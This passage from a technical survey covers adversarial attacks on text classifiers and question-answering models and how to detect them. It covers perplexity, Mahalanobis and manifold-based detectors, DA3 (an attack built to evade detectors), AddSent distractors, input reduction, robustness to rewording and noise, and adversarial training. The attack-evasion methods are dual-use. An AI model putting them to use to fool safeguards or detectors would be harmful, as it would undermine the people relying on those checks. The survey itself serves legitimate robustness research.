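Perplexity is high if a language model finds the text surprising. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

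If the language model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The language model is usually a general one such as GPT-2, so a low perplexity means that the text is ordinary English, not that it resembles the training set of the model under test.

Word-frequency detectors are based on the assumption that attacks tend to use words that are rare in the classifier's training set. One detector replaces the rare words in a text with common ones and measures how much the classifier's probability for its original prediction falls. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on a rare word.

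Mahalanobis distance uses the classifier's embedding of the whole text, a single vector $z$ from which its last layer works out the label:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding of the training examples, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those embeddings, which shows how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together.

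Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. A high first number then usually comes with a high second number. The inverse matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One altered text differs from the average by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). The Euclidean distance is 1.41 for both. The squared Mahalanobis distance is (1 + 1 − 1.6)/0.36 = 1.11 for the first text and (1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36 = 10 for the second, so the Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second text is about three times as far away by this measure because it combines a high first number with a low second one, which is rare in the training data.

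The calculation becomes fragile with 768 numbers. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found directions in which the embeddings of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, had a variance of only about $10^{-12}$. The standard deviation in those directions is one millionth, so a shift of 0.001 counts as 1,000 standard deviations. They therefore reduced the embeddings to 100 numbers and estimated the covariance from the most tightly grouped training examples, ignoring outliers.

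### Do attacked texts leave the surface of natural text?

The last measure in the table comes from image research. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and researchers often picture natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. The off-manifold conjecture is that attacked images fool classifiers because they lie off this surface.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested the conjecture on text. They trained a generator network to produce vectors that resemble the embeddings of natural text. The vectors it can produce make up the learned surface, which may consist of several separate pieces. To measure how far an embedding $t$ is from the surface, they sampled vectors from the generator and calculated the distance $\lVert t - \hat{t} \rVert$ to the nearest one, $\hat{t}$.

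They applied this to IMDB film reviews that BERT-Attack had altered to fool three models. BERT-Attack is a greedy attack that takes its replacements from BERT. The attacked reviews were clearly further from the surface than the originals. Reviews with random synonym replacements were about as far from it as the originals, so replacing words alone does not move a review off the surface.

Nguyen and Luu matched the number of edits only on average. If the attack changed 2% of the words in one review and 10% in another, the control changed 6% in both. This is unlikely to explain the result, since the distances of the attacked reviews shifted as a group. The bigger problem is that the control also differs from the attack in which words it replaces and where the replacements come from. BERT-Attack replaces the most influential words, and Chiang and Lee found that BERT rarely suggests true synonyms.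 A closer control would use BERT-Attack edits that failed to change the label.

The attack's stopping rule could also produce this pattern. BERT-Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the embedding probably ends up just past the boundary between positive and negative reviews. If positive and negative reviews lie on separate pieces of the surface, this boundary runs through the gap between them, and an embedding there is off the surface even when the words are ordinary.

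Nguyen and Luu also built a defence that replaces each embedding with its nearest point on the surface before classifying it. On IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.3% to 44.2% and under BERT-Attack from 1.0% to 33.7%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 92%. With a generator whose surface was a single connected piece, accuracy under BERT-Attack was only 4.3%. These results fit the idea of a gap between classes, because an embedding that has barely crossed the boundary may still be closer to the piece it came from.

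A masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words, can be used instead of a purpose-built surface. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) hide words, let the model fill the gaps, and check whether the classifier's output changes. The model should leave natural text mostly unchanged but return attacked text to more typical wording. The detector's best accuracy was 98.4% on news articles, 96.7% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2, a set of short film review extracts. But it could succeed even if the conjecture were false, because a more common word may undo the edit that changed the label.

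### Easy to detect, but by which measure?

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *DA3*, call attacked texts out-of-distribution and say that simple methods detect them easily. They tested two detectors. One flags a text if the classifier's highest probability is low, and the other flags it if the Mahalanobis distance is high. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label and the detector missed it. They report results for BERT on SST-2.

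| Attack | Success rate | After confidence-based detection | After distance-based detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 53.5% | 91.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 58.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 81.9% | 57.6% | 80.8% |
| A2T (synonyms, ranked by gradient) | 40.3% | 20.7% | 11.8% |

The detector based on confidence, which uses no training data, caught 44% of TextFooler's successful attacks, while the one based on distance from the training data caught only 3%. A2T was the exception, as the distance detector caught 71% of its successes. On CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, neither detector caught more than 3% of TextFooler's successes.

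The paper sets the thresholds at a "99% False Positive Rate" on the training data, but its results make sense only if this means the 99th percentile, which flags 1% of the training texts. A literal 99% false positive rate would flag 99% of natural texts and miss hardly any attacked text. The detector probably flags more than 1% of new natural texts, because classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

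The weak result for distance may also come from how Wang and colleagues calculated it. Their formula uses one average and one covariance matrix for all the training data. Suppose an embedding is a single number, with negative reviews centred on −3 and positive ones on +3, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attacked review at 0 is three standard deviations from the centre of either group, but the overall average is also 0, so the formula gives it a distance of zero. Wang and colleagues' own plot of BERT-Attack's results shows the attacked texts scattered between the two groups.

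Yoo and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class. The table gives their results for BERT on IMDB. Each figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the percent chance that a random attacked review looks more unusual than a random natural one. Random guessing would give 50.

| Measure | TextFooler | Stricter TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9 | 67.9 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
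| Word frequency | 87.1 | 78.4 | 90.8 | 70.9 |
| Gaussian per class | 94.5 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| Gaussian per class, with the corrections | 97.7 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 96.9 |

The second column shows the attack with Morris and colleagues' tighter constraints. Its texts score as more natural under a language model than ordinary TextFooler's, but they can be detected almost perfectly from the classifier's embeddings, which are unusual even though the text is fairly ordinary.

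Attacks are harder to detect in short texts. On SST-2, where the median length is 16 words instead of 161, the corrected Gaussian's AUC for TextFooler fell to 87.7. With a threshold that flags 10% of natural texts, it detected 66.1% of the attacked ones, compared with 33.3% for the version without the corrections. For the same attack on the same dataset and type of model, Wang and colleagues' distance detected 3%. A tester who reports that attacked texts are "detectable" therefore has to give the threshold and the exact formula.

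Attacked text also behaves differently from ordinary out-of-distribution text, which comes from a different source than the training data. On ordinary out-of-distribution text, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) reports an AUC of 98.8 for Mahalanobis distance and 93.7 for highest probability, using a BERT classifier trained on newsgroup posts. In most of Wang and colleagues' SST-2 results, highest probability scored better than Mahalanobis distance, although the datasets and the details of the methods differ.

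Wang and colleagues designed their attack, DA3, to avoid both detectors. They train a language model to propose replacement words that make the classifier confident in the wrong label and keep the embedding close to the training average. Against BERT on SST-2, DA3 succeeded on 77.2% of sentences, and on 54.2% after confidence-based detection, barely more than TextFooler. Without the confidence term, it succeeded on 98.3%, but only 47.3% escaped detection.

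Some of the attack's successes are invalid. In one CoLA example, it changed "The car was driven by John to Maine" to "The car was amounted by John to Maine", and the classifier correctly changed its answer from acceptable to unacceptable. We shouldn't expect a detector to flag such a sentence, because there is no reason for the classifier to be uncertain about it.

### Letting the attack continue past the first wrong answer

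Most attacks stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, so its confidence in that answer is low even if the text is ordinary. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much detectors rely on this low confidence. They let attacks on SST-2 and Yelp reviews continue until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9, which is typical of natural text. The table shows the share of TextFooler's texts against BERT that each method caught with a threshold that flags 10% of natural texts.

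| Measure | SST-2, first wrong answer | SST-2, confident wrong answer | Yelp, first wrong answer | Yelp, confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 64.0% | 31.2% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Yoo and colleagues' corrected Gaussian | 62.9% | 31.9% | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 45.7% | 49.9% |

Perplexity caught more texts when the attack continued, presumably because the additional edits made the wording stranger. The other two methods caught fewer, although the texts had moved further from the originals. On SST-2, confidence caught about half as many as before. People's ratings of how well the edits preserved meaning barely fell, from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5, averaged over three attacks.

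The Gaussian method measures distance in the embeddings and doesn't use the classifier's output probabilities, so its fall is more surprising. Yin and colleagues suggest that such methods only approximate the classifier's confidence. This is plausible because the last layer calculates the label from the same embedding. An attack can't change the label without moving that embedding, so some of the distance may be a by-product of the error.

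Distance must also contain other information, because when Yoo and colleagues pushed TextFooler's IMDB examples further towards the wrong class, their method's AUC fell only from 97.7 to 94.7. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. In Yin and colleagues' SST-2 test, the same method's AUC fell only from 86.5 to 81.5, while the share of texts it caught halved.

Yin and colleagues are too harsh when they say that existing detectors do "worse than random guess" on the confident errors. They compare the detectors' F1, which here combines the precision and recall of detection, with the 50 that a coin toss would score, but a coin toss flags half of all natural texts. A random detector that flags only 10% of them would score about 17, and the Gaussian method scored 45.

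The detector ADDMU measures a classifier's hidden uncertainty in two ways. It runs the classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. It also masks random words in the text and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. On SST-2, it caught 67.1% of TextFooler's texts when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer, and 62.0% of those that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. A confident prediction can therefore be fragile, but its fragility doesn't measure how far the text lies from the training data.

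Yin and colleagues also asked people to label texts that their detector had caught or missed. For the BAE attack on SST-2, they said the correct label had changed in 59.7% of the missed texts and 13.6% of the caught ones. In one missed text, the attack had changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen", which made it an ordinary negative review. If a tester filters out everything a detector flags, the remaining examples will look more natural, but a larger share of them may be invalid.

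### Word edits and character edits

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, also measure fragility, but in the embedding instead of the output. Their method ranks the words in a text by importance and masks the top 20 one at a time. For each masked word it records

$$s_k = 1 - \cos(e, \tilde{e}_k)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the full text and $\tilde{e}_k$ is the embedding with word $k$ masked. A small network then uses these values and the importance scores to decide whether somebody has attacked the text.

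Across three datasets, three attacks and two models, the average shift was about 1.9 times as large for attacked texts as for natural ones. The ratio was almost the same when Tuck and Verma masked random words (1.88) as when they masked the words with the largest gradients (1.93). The whole representation seems unstable, not just the part that depends on the altered words.

Random masking was less useful for detection, though. When words were ranked by gradient, accuracy averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model was 83% for BERT-Attack, 89% for TextFooler and 93% for DeepWordBug, compared with 50% for guessing. Tuck and Verma say the method achieves over 85%, which is true of the overall average, but five of the six BERT-Attack results are lower.

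For word attacks, the rankings that were better at finding the altered words also gave better detection, with a correlation of 0.655 for BERT-Attack and 0.517 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug, a character attack that misspells words, the correlation was −0.103, indistinguishable from zero. On IMDB, masking random words was enough to detect misspellings with about 93% accuracy, so the detector evidently doesn't need to find a misspelled word to detect its effect.

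A detector trained on misspellings was poor at recognising BERT-Attack's edits, with an F1 of 0.649 compared with 0.943 on misspellings. A detector trained on BERT-Attack's edits transferred much better, with an F1 of 0.862 on misspellings. Different attacks therefore make text unusual in different ways, and a detector's success on one attack is weak evidence that it will recognise another.

Tuck and Verma kept only attacked texts that had changed the label, and Yoo and colleagues did the same in their main tests. This makes it impossible to tell whether the edits or the errors caused the unusual embeddings. To separate the two, a tester could compare successful attacks with failed ones that made the same number of similar edits. If both groups lie equally far from the training data, distance can't explain why only one group fooled the model. Measuring distance with a model that the attack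 didn't target would also help.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that how well detection works depends on the model. They took texts altered to fool BERT and tried them on LLaMA2-7B, a larger language model. TextFooler's SST-2 texts fooled it 23.8% of the time, and confidence-based detection lowered that only to 23.0%. The same kind of detection had removed nearly half of the successes against BERT. The comparison isn't exact, since LLaMA2 answered from a prompt and only some of the texts fooled it.

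### Errors in the middle of the data

Even if every attacked text were far from the training data, that distance might not cause the models' errors. Image researchers have also found errors on inputs drawn from the data distribution itself. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used an artificial task whose data distribution they knew exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

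A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but a gradient search confined to the sphere found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Every point on the sphere is equally probable, so these errors cannot be out-of-distribution.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. If it gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

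$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. A small error rate is therefore enough to put an error close to almost every point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical attacks by itself, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Text is even further from this setting, since a tester can't move from one sentence to another in tiny steps.

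Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found adversarial images both off and on the surface where the image data lie. They attacked images of letters made by a generator with known settings, such as rotation and font. Ordinary attacks moved images off the surface almost at a right angle, and the nearest point on it to the altered image was nearly always the original. They then searched along the surface by adjusting the generator's settings and found errors there too, though with more difficulty. On handwritten characters, where they had to learn the surface, one such change removed the tail of an "8". They regard errors on the surface as ordinary failures to generalise, and training on them improved accuracy on unaltered images.

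Text models make similar errors on sentences that a reviewer might write, such as one with "film" changed to "films", and on passages from Wikipedia's edit history. Unusual inputs alone can't easily explain these errors.

### Applying the measures to question answering

All the detection results above come from tasks where the model chooses one of a few labels. The tasks among these most like reading comprehension involve two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Yin and colleagues found attacks on that task harder to detect. At a 10% false alarm rate, detecting attacks by the model's highest probability caught 56.7% of TextFooler's examples on that task, compared with 95.2% on news articles.

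In question answering, Cao and colleagues used perplexity only to judge the quality of the text TASA produced. Their figures don't show whether the model failed because the passage was unusual.

Confidence is harder to interpret for answer spans. If a model gives "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" a probability of 0.5 each, its highest probability is only 0.5, even though both spans come from the same part of the passage. Confidence also depends on when the attack stops. AddAny stops as soon as it succeeds, so the model's confidence in its wrong answer will often be low. AddOneSent has no such rule, so the model may choose a wrong answer with full confidence.

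To use Mahalanobis distance, the tester first has to choose an embedding, since a span-selecting model produces one for every token. One added sentence would barely change the average over the passage, and the embedding at the chosen answer might mostly reflect the model's error. The tester also can't fit a separate average for each class, because span selection has no classes.

Perplexity is simple to calculate but misses fluent distractors, partly because it averages over the passage. Suppose a 150-token passage has a perplexity of 20 and a tester adds a 12-token distractor with a perplexity of 60. The perplexity of the whole rises only to

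$$\exp\left(\frac{150 \ln 20 + 12 \ln 60}{162}\right) \approx 21.7$$

Many natural passages will score higher than that. Ten tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000 would raise the total to about 28, and would stand out if the tester scored each sentence separately. The distractor might not stand out even then, because a good English sentence can have a perplexity of 60. BAE's edits to reviews may also be hard to spot, because a language model proposes the replacement words. Yoo and colleagues caught only 22.2% of these edits on SST-2 when they used perplexity with a 10% false alarm rate.

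The other reason is that testers normally calculate perplexity without the question, although a distractor is unusual because of its pairing with the question. Putting the question before the passage might even make the distractor look less surprising, because the language model would already have seen most of the distractor's words.

A better measure would compare the question and the passage. For each training example, the tester could calculate the fraction of the question's content words that appear in each sentence outside the answer sentence, and record the highest fraction. In AddSent's example about ABC, the distractor repeats four of the question's six content words: "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution". If only 1% of training examples had a non-answer sentence with that much overlap, the altered example would be out-of-distribution by this measure, even though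 every sentence in it is ordinary.

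## Working out what a wrong answer shows

When a model answers a question correctly but fails after a tester alters the question or the context, the strangeness of the new text is only one possible reason. The edit may have changed the correct answer. It may have disrupted a shortcut the model was using, such as matching a few words of the question. Or the model's answers may vary from one run to the next, in which case it might have got the original wrong on a second try.

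| Possible reason | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered example is invalid | People answer it without seeing the original | They also give a different answer, or none |
| The input is strange | Make random edits of the same kind and size | They do about as much damage |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Remove parts of the question or context | The answer survives without words that a person would need |
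| The answer varies anyway | Run the model repeatedly on the unaltered example | It gets the original wrong about as often |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so the controls mostly show how much of the drop in score each one accounts for. In the MORPHEUS experiments, random inflections lowered BERT's F1 by about 2 points and adversarially chosen ones lowered it by about 10, so odd word endings in general explain only about a fifth of the drop.

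Variation between runs matters a great deal for a model that samples its answers, but hardly at all for one like BERT, which normally returns the same span for the same input. Suppose a sampling model gets each question right on 90% of tries. If a tester keeps the questions the model got right once and asks them again unchanged, the model will get about 10% of them wrong. If the tester instead tries up to 20 rewordings of each question that don't affect the model's accuracy, stopping at the first wrong answer, the "attack" will succeed on $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of questions. A fair comparison would allow the same 20 tries for the unaltered question.

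### Deleting words until the question means nothing

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) looked for shortcuts by removing words from questions, a method they call input reduction. Like TASA, it rates each word by how much the probability of the model's answer falls when that word is removed, but it estimates the fall from the gradient to save time. It deletes the least important word, checks that the model still returns exactly the same span, and repeats until the answer would change. Exploring up to five alternatives at each step helps it find very short questions.

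In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model, DrQA, still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. On a sample of 200 questions that DrQA had answered correctly, people scored 80.58 F1 with the full question and 31.72 with the reduced one. Feng and colleagues also showed people each reduced question next to a version shortened to the same length by removing words at random. People preferred the reduced question 53.70% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

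The comparison with people somewhat favors DrQA. The program accepts a deletion only if DrQA's answer stays the same, so DrQA is guaranteed to get all 200 reduced questions right. A person would also do better if the deletions were chosen to preserve that person's answers. A fairer comparison would measure how often DrQA keeps its answer when the same number of words are deleted at random.

The individual steps are more informative than the final fragments. In another passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but DrQA still chose Stanford, and the probability it assigned to the start of the answer rose from 0.90 to 0.92. Its confidence remained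 high even when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?" and fell only when "Where" was removed.

Reduced questions alone don't show how a model handles full questions, because they are unlike the training data. SQuAD's question writers would not have asked just "did". A model trained on the original dataset must return a span for any question, and it has not been trained to be unsure about fragments. Feng and colleagues compare reduced questions to "rubbish examples" from image research, which belong to no category but still get confident predictions. DrQA's answer to "did" could mean that it ignores most of the full question, or just that it returns a prominent span when the question is nonsense.

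The loss of "Broncos" is better evidence, since the rest of the question is intact. A tester could go further and replace "Broncos" with "Panthers", which gives an ordinary question with a known answer, the San Jose State facility. If the model still answered "Stanford University", the cause couldn't be that the question was a strange fragment.

### Which question words a model uses

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured the importance of words with integrated gradients. This method starts from an empty question, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up the gradient along the way:

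$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in the question's embeddings, $x'_i$ is the matching number for the empty question, and $F$ is the probability of the model's answer. The scores add up to the total change in probability. If an answer has a probability of 0.2 with an empty question and 0.9 with the full one, the words' scores add up to 0.7. The points between the empty question and the full one are vectors that match no text, so the scores also depend on how the model treats such inputs.

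Mudrakarta and colleagues then used the scores to design attacks. Their clearest results come from a model that answers questions about pictures. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, the model correctly answered "very", and it gave the same answer when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical". It kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. But it kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, so much of its apparent reliance on one word is reliance on the picture.

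They also put phrases in front of the questions. Three of the phrases use words the model relied on heavily, and the other three are a control.

| Phrase in front of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% |
| in not many words | 32.5% |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% |
| answer this for me (control) | 49.8% |
| tell me (control) | 51.3% |
| answer this (control) | 55.7% |

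The control phrases lowered scores by 5 to 11 points, and the attack phrases lowered them by 26 to 29. An unfamiliar opening therefore lowers scores somewhat whatever its wording, but most of the drop from the attack phrases depends on their particular words.

For reading comprehension, the analysis covered 1,000 AddSent examples whose original versions the model had answered correctly. The attack failed 63% of the time when the distractor lacked a noun or adjective from the question that had been important to the model, and 40% of the time otherwise. For example, "Australia" was important in a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia. A distractor about New Zealand didn't fool the model, but a version that kept "Australia" did.

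This fits a model that relies on a few particular words, though the evidence is less clear than it seems. A distractor without an important noun also shares fewer words with the question. In three of the five repaired attacks that Mudrakarta and colleagues print, including the one about Australia, they also moved the distractor to the front of the passage.

### Testing a model that writes its answer

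Models that generate answers from a prompt need different tests. A chat model given the question "did" might ask what the user means, which is the right response. The tester also has to grade free text and allow for answers that vary between runs, which can happen even with sampling turned off because of small differences in how the servers carry out the calculation.

The prompt has no standard wording, so testers often ask another model to write several versions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) does this for SQuAD, with instructions such as to make the question more concise or to move the expected answer type nearer the start. It also includes a validity check suited to reading comprehension, which is whether both wordings call for exactly the same answer span from the same passage.

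Much of the recent work on these models is about ordinary variation, where the edits are not chosen to cause errors. The average score can be misleading in such cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then answers them all twice more, once unchanged and once with irrelevant text in front.

| First run → second run | Same question again | Irrelevant text in front |
|---|---|---|
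| Right → right | 76 | 74 |
| Right → wrong | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong → right | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong → wrong | 16 | 14 |
| Score on the second run | 80 | 80 |

Every run scores 80. The grade changed on 12 questions with the irrelevant text and on 8 without it, so the text accounts for only about 4. A tester who kept only the 80 questions the model first got right would report an attack success rate of 7.5% and miss the 6 questions that improved.

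### Irrelevant text that leaves the score alone

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found this pattern in eight models in *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026). They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and put 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as "grfogdm" and "dhnypju", in front of them. They ran each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, spreading the second 20 runs over ten different texts.

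For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers. If one question goes from 18 correct runs to 8 and another from 4 to 14, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change, which they call instability, is 50 points. They also measured the average fall on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

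| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Fall on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
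| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The last two columns already allow for chance. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups from the runs without the text and measured how much the groups differed. For gpt-4.1, chance accounted for 2.2 of the 6.5 points of instability they first observed. The correction matters even more for the worst tenth of questions, because selecting those with the largest falls also selects the unluckiest runs.

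Accuracy changed by 2.3 points or less in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on the factual questions of SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In one printed example, the question is 22 / 2 + 9. Without the made-up words, gpt-5.4 began by writing "19", worked out that the sum was 20 and corrected itself. With them, it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and stopped there. The added text seems to have changed an answer that was already unreliable. Across the questions, results tended to change more where gpt-5.4 was already inconsistent, but the correlation was only 0.21, and the inconsistency did not predict whether results would get better or worse.

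The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another, although each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. If irrelevant text makes one model miss a question, a tester therefore can't assume it will make another model miss it too.

These figures probably overstate the problem for models that reason before answering, since Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. When they told gpt-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3. But the made-up words are a much milder test than distractors written for each question, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than half in *Lost in the Noise*.

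### Misspelled and reworded questions

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (September 2026) tested how random typing errors affect open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They mistyped, doubled or dropped letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions. The errors lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by as much as 10.6%. But on MMLU-Pro, two small Gemma models did slightly better with the errors than on the clean questions.

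Small gains like these may be due to chance. Kodavali and Singh generated the errors with three random seeds, and on MMLU the average standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.47 to 1.01. They also argue that the altered questions follow the same distribution as the originals, because a statistical test found no difference in word frequencies. This is weak evidence, since a test that compares only word frequencies can't distinguish "someone" from "slmeone" if each occurs equally often.

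*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), a study of rewording, has a much better control. It gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording caused more disagreement than repetition in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

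Their main study covers more than twenty models and six benchmarks. For each question, they estimate $A$, the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly, and average two quantities over the benchmark:

$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1 - A)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[A^k\right]$$

Access@5 is the chance that a model answers at least one of five wordings of a question correctly, and Reliable@5 is the chance that it answers all five correctly. Suppose one model answers every wording of 60% of the questions correctly and no wording of the rest, while a second model answers 60% of the wordings of every question correctly. Both have an average accuracy of 60%, but the first scores 60% on both measures, while the second scores 99% on Access@5 and 8% on Reliable@5.

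Real models differ less, but the effect is still large. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average on MMLU, yet Llama 3 is 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

Reliable@5 also gives a baseline for deliberate attacks. An attacker who tries five rewordings needs only one wrong answer, so even harmless rewordings picked without any search would succeed against the erratic model 92% of the time. A paraphrase attack must succeed more often than that to show that its search helps.

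The original right answer may have been a fluke. For the median model, the result on the benchmark's own wording was the opposite of the result on most wordings for 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. If a model gets the original right but most rewordings wrong, an edit that produces a wrong answer only returns the model to its usual result.

### Requiring the right answer every time

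*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to tasks that most people find easy. One task shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

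Ordinary errors could produce a fall of that size without any special weakness for variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The benchmark's easy tasks are also harder for these models than everyday prompts, even though nobody attacked the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Most of the wrong answers (73%) were failures of visual perception rather than reading.

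## Training on altered examples

Developers can retrain a model on altered questions and contexts that it got wrong by adding them to the training data as ordinary text. They can also leave the text unchanged and shift its embeddings during training, using the same gradient step that fails to produce a sentence when testers use it as an attack. Researchers call both methods adversarial training, although they protect against different things.

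### Shifting the embeddings

The second procedure has the same objective as adversarial training for images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, e + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here, $e$ is the list of embeddings for the whole text $x$, $y$ is the correct output, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The inner part looks for the shift $\delta$, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that shift.

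Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied this to text. Finding the exact worst shift would take too long, so they approximate it with one step along the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_e L(\theta, e, y)$$

Each training step then lowers the sum of two losses, one at the original embeddings and one at the shifted ones. The method also rescales the embeddings to a standard size. Otherwise training could make the embeddings ten times longer, and a shift of length $\varepsilon$ would matter only a tenth as much.

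In the toy vocabulary, "moved" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2). With a gradient of (1, −1) and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the shifted vector is (1.07, 0.13). This shift is useless as an attack because the nearest token is still "moved". In training, the vector doesn't need to be turned back into a word, so the developer feeds it directly into the model and keeps the original answer.

The benefit comes from what this does to the loss around each real word. For a small $\varepsilon$, the worst loss within reach is approximately

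$$L(\theta, e, y) + \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$$

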